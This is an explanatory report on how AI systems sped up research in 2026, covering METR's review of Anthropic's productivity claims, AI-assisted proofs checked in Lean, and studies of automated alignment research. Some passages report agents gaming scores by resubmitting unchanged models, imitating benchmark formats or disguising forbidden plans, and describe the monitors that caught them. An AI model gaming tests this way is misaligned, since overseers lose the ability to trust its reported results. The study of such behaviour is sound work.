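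Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

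An earlier case shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

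The factor of two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

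The ratio here also depends heavily on the baseline. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate, while METR got 1.9 by comparing recent growth with the average over 19 months. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate for part of that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to want its research to look productive, but it also had reason to want a low figure, since a high one would bring it closer to its own threshold.

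### Faster research under human direction

The people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that this would soon change. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

AI could speed up research a great deal without taking over any of the researcher's judgement. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and 36 hours on everything else. If AI reduced the 36 hours to nothing, she would do a week's research in four hours, ten times as fast as before. No tool makes the other work instantaneous, so a real tenfold speed-up would probably require AI to take over some of the judgement too, but a three- or fourfold speed-up would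 not. Without a much more precise measurement of the labour uplift, nobody can tell from the overall pace whether AI has taken over any of that judgement.

People at Anthropic are also directing AI work less closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, Mint reports. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, and researchers separately review the results they asked for. But with so many agents, people can follow only a small part of how the results were produced, and an agent may make many minor research decisions that nobody reviews.

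Anthropic's index could provide better evidence on this than the speed of its progress if Anthropic published the share of work Claude leads in each of Epoch AI's six phases of research. If the 26% is mostly building and running experiments, a grading limit would explain it well. If Claude's share is also rising in decisions and analysis, and outside raters agree with the ratings, that would be evidence of transfer, even while AL5 stays at zero.

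## Research in mathematics, where proofs can be checked

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still have to review much of what their agents produce. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the reviewing because it can check a fully written-out proof line by line. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, and these results are the best evidence so far of what AI can achieve in research when reviewing is not the obstacle.

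### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013 that reduces the need for repeated checking by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains.

The sum of two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, is even because 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. A reader accepts this equation at a glance, but a proof in Lean has to include the rule that justifies it, and that rule must have a proof that goes back to the axioms. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, instead of starting from the axioms every time.

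Formal proofs are usually longer than ordinary written ones, and mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that well-known formalisations, including one that the mathematician Terence Tao organised, needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Models can now do much of this work. Claude has written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the new part, as Anthropic points out, was the verification.

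A proof checker is an excellent grader for RL because, like a unit test, it gives the same result every time. Google DeepMind used the proof checker Lean this way to train AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The *Nature* paper on that result appeared in November 2025, according to Lean's timeline.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the original problem. Its natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 gives 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and an agent that proves the trivial version earns the reward without solving the original.

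A famous open problem is a poor training task on its own, because a model learns nothing when every attempt fails. A model that solves one must have learned how from easier problems or existing mathematics, which is a form of transfer, but only within mathematics.

After training, the same program can filter a model's results. If a model writes a thousand proofs, mathematicians need to look only at those the kernel accepts. But the filter doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions already in the literature (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*). Lean would have accepted formal versions of those solutions even though they weren't new.

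### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The sum converges when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

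The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error is below about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar bound for larger numbers, where nobody can count the primes.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem. His starting point, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, was a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov wanted to limit the number of solutions, *N*, that an equation can have. He built a polynomial with a zero at every solution, repeated *m* times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

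*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each zero repeats ten times, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method did not carry over to ordinary primes.

Alpöge found a substitute for differentiation, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge writes that he "guided us to the right situation" and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he began working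 on the problem in earnest on October 6. The breakthrough came on November 15, and a more general version followed a day later.

Alpöge chose the problem, the analogy with Stepanov's work and the general direction, while Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and much of the later argument. Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Claude did more than the clearly specified work that OpenAI's research intern is supposed to carry out, because Alpöge could not have specified steps that he did not fully understand.

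This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. It is still fairly credible, since a mathematician who has proved the Riemann hypothesis has good reason to claim as much credit as he can.

### How mathematicians certified 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, because a machine-written draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Nobody could read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. They and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked several things:

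- **The statement.** The theorem at the end of the proof had to be the real Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a definition, and two independent comparison tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).
- **The code.** Dozens of people rebuilt the proof from the files without finding an error.
- **The assumptions.** Sutherland confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the conclusion as an assumption.
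- **The checkers.** Lean's kernel could itself have a bug, so the proof also went through other checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The checkers worked on an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code.

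The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared on November 25. The generalised result covers a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function for which mathematicians have proposed a similar hypothesis.

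Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, but that he did not yet understand why the hypothesis is true (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, expects the road to real understanding to be "long and difficult". The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

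### Other results from autumn 2026

In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page paper. In finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has a direction that it only rescales, so it maps the line in that direction into itself. The question, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, is what happens in infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

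Claude built an operator with no invariant subspaces. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction, which starts from nilpotent operators on finite-dimensional spaces. Applying a nilpotent operator enough times turns every vector into zero. For example, an operator that sends (*a*, *b*, *c*) to (0, *a*, *b*) does so after three applications. Claude combined such operators in larger and larger spaces, added small perturbations and took the limit. Every finite stage has invariant subspaces, but the limit has none. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

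Two days later, OpenAI published six papers by an internal model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An exotic sphere is a space that matches an ordinary sphere under continuous stretching and bending, but not if the deformation also has to be smooth. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but whether they exist in four remained open for decades, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts.

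OpenAI's model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres. One of the papers distinguishes them from the ordinary sphere with Khovanov homology, a calculation that gives the same result for any two spaces that match smoothly, but a different one for the new spheres than for the ordinary sphere. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the Lean proof takes another route and establishes only the main result, that a four-dimensional exotic sphere exists. Other results, including that there are infinitely many, rest on the papers, and OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof may contain problems. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford, whose earlier work the model partly built on, said the proof contained new ideas.

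OpenAI had already released hundreds of results on October 6, when it also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis keeps the zeros of the zeta function at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*) that he had not expected to see it proved in his lifetime. By November, mathematicians had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through. A proof without a formal version that a computer can check still needs human reviewers, who are as scarce in mathematics as they were at the software company that doubled its pull requests.

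An attack on a cryptographic scheme can be tested even though it isn't a proof. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had not been deployed, but it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

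The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Researchers can test such an attack on a small version of a scheme by seeing whether a forged signature passes the usual check. For the full-sized version, they may have to calculate how much work the attack would take. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

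The table shows how people and AI systems divided the work.

| Result | Where the problem came from | Who found the approach | Who or what checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859; Alpöge chose to work on it | Alpöge set the direction, Claude led the later steps | Lean and Mathlib communities, using several proof checkers |
| Invariant subspaces | Mathematicians, decades ago | An internal Claude model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |
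| Four-dimensional exotic spheres | Mathematicians, decades ago | An internal OpenAI model | Lean, for the main result |
| OpenAI's October results | Mathematicians' open problems | OpenAI's models | Mathematicians, who still have many to read |
| HAWK | A public candidate for a standard | Claude Mythos Preview, with one researcher | HAWK's designers, who withdrew it |

### Whether the results are original

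These results refute the claim that trained models cannot do original research. Claude could not have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no one else had one. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a month before Claude's proof appeared, Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

Some mathematicians would still call the originality limited. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) covers the reaction to an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University pointed out that the model had followed an approach mathematicians had been developing for years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford thought that AI let mathematicians prove more things without widening the range of ideas they can explore.

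Antieau's point also applies to most human proofs. Stepanov's method had been available for 57 years before Alpöge and Claude found a way to adapt it. Abouzaid's objection is harder to answer. He made it before the November and December proofs, and Manolescu has since seen new ideas in one of them. But mathematicians will need time to work out whether the Riemann proof contains concepts they can use elsewhere or mainly an enormous amount of skilful calculation.

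The results also bear on research judgement. Lean can check whether an intermediate result is true, but not whether it will help with the final proof. Over weeks of work, Claude had to choose among many true statements and possible methods, and nothing graded those choices. Training on checkable outcomes may therefore teach a model to make good decisions along the way. That would contradict the grading-limit hypothesis if the hypothesis means that models can learn only the steps that somebody scores.

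### Who chooses the questions

People supplied nearly all the problems. In July, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and thanked a friend "for asking about it" (The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). Mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). The same month, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to spend at least eight hours on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and it returned a proof after one hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

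The best evidence that a model can find its own question comes from August, when an Anthropic employee with no specialist training in mathematics asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that Claude worked for a day and a half, used 60 subagents and tried 650 ideas. It failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Andrew Sutherland told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that the work showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

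Claude recognised that a by-product of a failed attempt was worth pursuing, which takes some judgement. But mathematicians had been improving this bound for decades, so they had already set a record and decided that beating it mattered. The five papers accompanying OpenAI's main paper on exotic spheres also go beyond the original conjecture. They would be better evidence of judgement if the model chose their topics itself, but OpenAI's staff may have asked for them.

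It is unclear how much Alpöge contributed in November, since the success after August's attempt could have come from his guidance or from a stronger model. It is also unknown how many problems models have tried and failed to solve, because companies announce their successes more often than their failures.

A famous open problem already reflects much human judgement, because generations of mathematicians have agreed that it matters and ruled out the easy approaches. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists understanding and judgement among the products of mathematics, and says that they often develop when mathematicians guide their own research. In a letter described in Diario Extra's *La ciencia y matemáticas tienen autores, pero no dueños* (2026), twenty-five Fields Medal winners warned that solving problems is not the same as understanding mathematics.

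Mathematicians could test directly whether models can propose useful conjectures. They could ask models and people for new conjectures in the same field, rank them without knowing who wrote them, and see years later which had led to useful work. Even this test would be slow and partly subjective.

### When checking takes longer

The mathematical results also provide little evidence about fields where each idea needs an experiment. Claude could try 650 ideas in a day and a half because trying one mostly meant writing and reasoning. A researcher who needs a training run to test each idea has to reject most ideas before testing them, and success in mathematics doesn't show how well a model would do that.

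AI companies have an easier task than mathematicians in one respect, because they can use a training method that nobody understands if it reliably improves their models. A mathematician with a 17-million-line proof still wants to know why the theorem is true. However, AI companies can't confirm that a method is reliable as quickly as Lean's kernel can confirm a proof.

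## Finding fixes and judging ideas in alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers can check some of this work almost as easily as a formal proof. For example, they can train a small model to stop flattering users and test it the same afternoon. Other work can't yet be tested this way, such as a plan for supervising far more capable models. Two studies from August 2026, both with authors at Anthropic, each cover one of these kinds of work. Together they allow a comparison, within one field, between raising a score and judging what is worth doing.

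### How agents searched for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train each of ten failures out of a small open-weight model. Benchmarks already measure these failures, which included sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, reward hacking, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

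Four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Once the monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, which the other agents could read and build on.

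The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average would be 42% but the geometric mean would be 26%. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The team also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

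### Whether the fixes held

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The team then tested the fixes on another benchmark for each failure, which the agents had never seen and could not access. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten.

Another test used Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The fixes reduced that behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks, because the team had used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to take forward. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not generalise when agents trained against only one benchmark, so variety mattered, as it did in the experiments on training environments.

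The fixes transferred, but only to new tests of the same failure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes still work after extensive RL on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

In another test, closer to commercial practice, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on repairing an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's Petri score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising Petri scores directly, so this result lacks the independent test used for the small models.

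The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score through random variation. In others, it imitated the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes less reassuring case studies at Arcadia Impact. Agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and they often raised scores without achieving the purpose of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred code changes, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

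### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

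In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure over 48 hours. At a steady pace, the agents would have made about 20 attempts in the 6.4 hours they took to beat the best of about four untested human ideas. On three of the failures, the human result was easy to beat because no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours, or about 27 attempts.

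Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from testing, which was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The quality of the first idea also seems to have mattered little. The team started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent that can test three methods an hour soon recovers from a poor start, which it could not do if its experiments took weeks.

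The agents mostly relied on known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an established approach. Similarly, agents in the speedrun tried hundreds of combinations of the same few settings. When the team required agents to propose methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method reduced power seeking much more in the Petri tests but did worse on sycophancy.

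Language models may be poor judges of novelty, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

An earlier study found a similar pattern on the single problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, for about $18,000. This problem also had a score that the agents could check repeatedly.

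### Choosing between proposals

Researchers deciding what to work on have to compare untested ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this in AI safety.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests do not cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

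At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% where the researcher supplying the label felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing these labels with the scores of other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler.

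Of the 19 models they tested, Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The average was about 52%, and the lowest score was 41%.

### How much 92 pairs can show

With so few pairs, chance has a large effect on the scores. For a score of 60%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.10

So Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% (guessing) to 70%. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or more, but if 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would. TASTE is therefore weak evidence that any of the models has research judgement in this field.

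The evidence that people did better is somewhat stronger. With the human figure's own margin of about 9 points included, people led by 17 points, plus or minus 13. But the calculation treats the pairs as independent, even though they draw on only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. The table shows how the comparison changes with the choice of pairs.

| Pairs | Fable 5 | Researchers |
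| --- | --- | --- |
| All 92 | 60% | 77% |
| The 52 without the four most frequent proposals | 62% | about 70% |
| The 74 with proposals for different questions | 69% with the questions shown, 61% without | 76% |
| The 18 with proposals for the same question | 31% with the question shown, 47% without | 82% |

Without the most frequent proposals, the human lead shrinks to about 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The last two rows suggest one reason for the models' poor scores. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions to judge the ideas on their merits. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average. Some of the errors may therefore come from a tendency to follow the prompt closely, which developers might be able to correct, though 18 pairs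 is a very small sample.

Baig and colleagues tested models released between October 2025 and July 2026, and the newer ones did not consistently do better. Fable 5, from June 2026, scored highest, but of the four July models, Opus 5 scored 51% and the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48% each. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model tested, scored 56%, apparently because it did well on pairs containing the most frequent proposals. The 10-point margin could hide a modest improvement, but not a rise from chance to the human level. The July models are much better than Haiku 4.5 at programming and mathematics, so whatever produced those gains does not seem to have helped much here.

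This fits the grading-limit hypothesis but conflicts with Anthropic's own test on recorded research sessions, in which Claude Mythos Preview often suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken. The two tests measure different decisions. A project already under way has code and results that may show what has gone wrong, while a new proposal comes with much less evidence. OpenAI's staff, who use agents daily, also still think they choose research directions better than the agents do.

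### Why judgement may lag

Testing research proposals is slow and expensive. The researchers rated the TASTE proposals as possible four-month projects for two people, each with up to $15,000 of compute a month. One project could cost $120,000 in compute, and all 50 could cost $6 million and take 400 person-months of work. Even then, a good idea might fail because of a bug, or a poor one might turn up something useful by luck.

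Expert opinion is quicker but still takes a lot of expert time. Four researchers each spent about half an hour on each of 45 questions, including the discussion. That comes to 90 hours, or roughly one hour for each of the 92 labels. This is manageable for a test, but a company would need far more labels for training, and many of them would be wrong.

The 77% agreement gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

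*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives *q* ≈ 0.87. About one label in eight would be wrong, and a model with perfect judgement would score only 87%.

The researchers' discussions show several reasons for their disagreements. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. In 23%, they made different predictions about experimental results, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experiment could eventually settle disagreements about results, but not about how to weigh these qualities. So a single grader for research judgement would have to combine predictions about facts with someone's priorities.

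The stakes are higher in alignment than in most fields. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that agents could make a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone, and that neither they nor the people supervising them would notice the mistake. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues more hopefully that agents that are good at experiments could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate harder work. Success on measurable problems could then help with problems that are harder to measure, as long as people can tell when an evaluation method has really improved.

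### Training models to predict good research

One way around the shortage of labels is to use existing results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from published papers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method had done better on benchmarks, and let it look up related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while o3, a stronger model without this training, did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, the trained system was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%.

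So developers can train at least one part of research judgement, and a general model's poor score doesn't prove it can't learn. But the training worked because each pair had a measured winner, and the pairs came from projects that somebody had thought worth finishing and publishing. On unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy fell to 64%. It also predicted only which method would do better on a given benchmark, not whether improving on that benchmark was worthwhile.

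Citations might capture more of a project's importance. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise the more cited of two papers from the same field and period. It did better than leading general models, and the team then used it as a grader to train another model to propose ideas. But papers also collect citations because their authors are well known or their topic is fashionable, so a model trained this way could learn to propose fashionable work. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, used how quickly papers gather citations to test models without such training. The models did badly, but the project's creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure.

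*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This tests whether a model can spot a faulty plan before anyone uses compute on it. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, so a low score may reflect a badly run experiment that nobody could have predicted from the proposal.

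A model that learned to choose experiments well would be valuable even if it ran them no faster. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on compute, since a team that picks the right experiments learns more from the same number of chips.

### Whether experts can tell which ideas will succeed

TASTE scores models by whether they agree with researchers, so it can't show which proposals would have succeeded. In the prediction study, experts scored 49% on a closely related task, which is no better than chance. If the researchers TASTE relies on are no more accurate, a model could often disagree with them and still have good judgement.

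In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether expert ratings of research ideas match ratings of the finished work. Forty-three researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by a person or a language model, and reviewers then rated the results without knowing which was which. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. After the projects were finished, ratings of the AI ideas fell much further than ratings of the human ideas. Experts reading the proposals had evidently missed weaknesses that appeared during the work.

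The TASTE researchers also had only about six minutes for each proposal and four more to discuss it. The models wrote short answers and could not search the web. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither they nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but most of the other models did not improve.

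The study of the ten failures offers an easier way to test judgement against results. Its agents described 1,601 methods before knowing how well they would work, and nearly all now have a score. Somebody could show pairs of these descriptions to models and to experienced researchers and ask which method scored higher. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to make this kind of forecast, so that agents can choose which resource-intensive experiments to run first. The comparison would show whether agents can recognise a good idea or only find one by trying many, but only for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

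## How progress could continue or stall

Even a model with excellent research judgement might not take over an AI company's research, because experiments need compute and people could decide to hold the model back. Progress could take four courses. Automation could spread until AI does most research. Gains could stop near the limit of what graders can score. Progress could slow because the remaining human work, or a shortage of compute for experiments, delays everything else. Finally, companies or governments could restrain training. These courses can overlap, since faster automation gives people more reason for restraint.

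### Automation spreads until AI does most research

In this scenario, better models do more of the research, which produces the next models sooner, and each generation takes over work the last one couldn't do. OpenAI is planning for something like this. It announced its March 2028 goal in October 2025, by which time it had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki based the plan on continued scaling, particularly of the compute a model uses while working on a problem.

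The goal may since have become easier to reach. The Decoder's article describes a fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects, but in September 2026 OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision. A system at AL4 still has a human supervisor, so it might fit only the newer description.

Some forecasters expect more progress, and sooner. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In November 2026, its members predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to do every part of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%,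 but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The group's dates have moved a lot within a year:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it.
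- In August, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly earlier dates.
- By November, the group expected a superhuman researcher sooner than Kokotajlo had expected an Automated Coder in the spring. Another member, Eli Lifland, had moved his median for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate has a wide margin of error and depends on redacted evidence, so the forecast does too.

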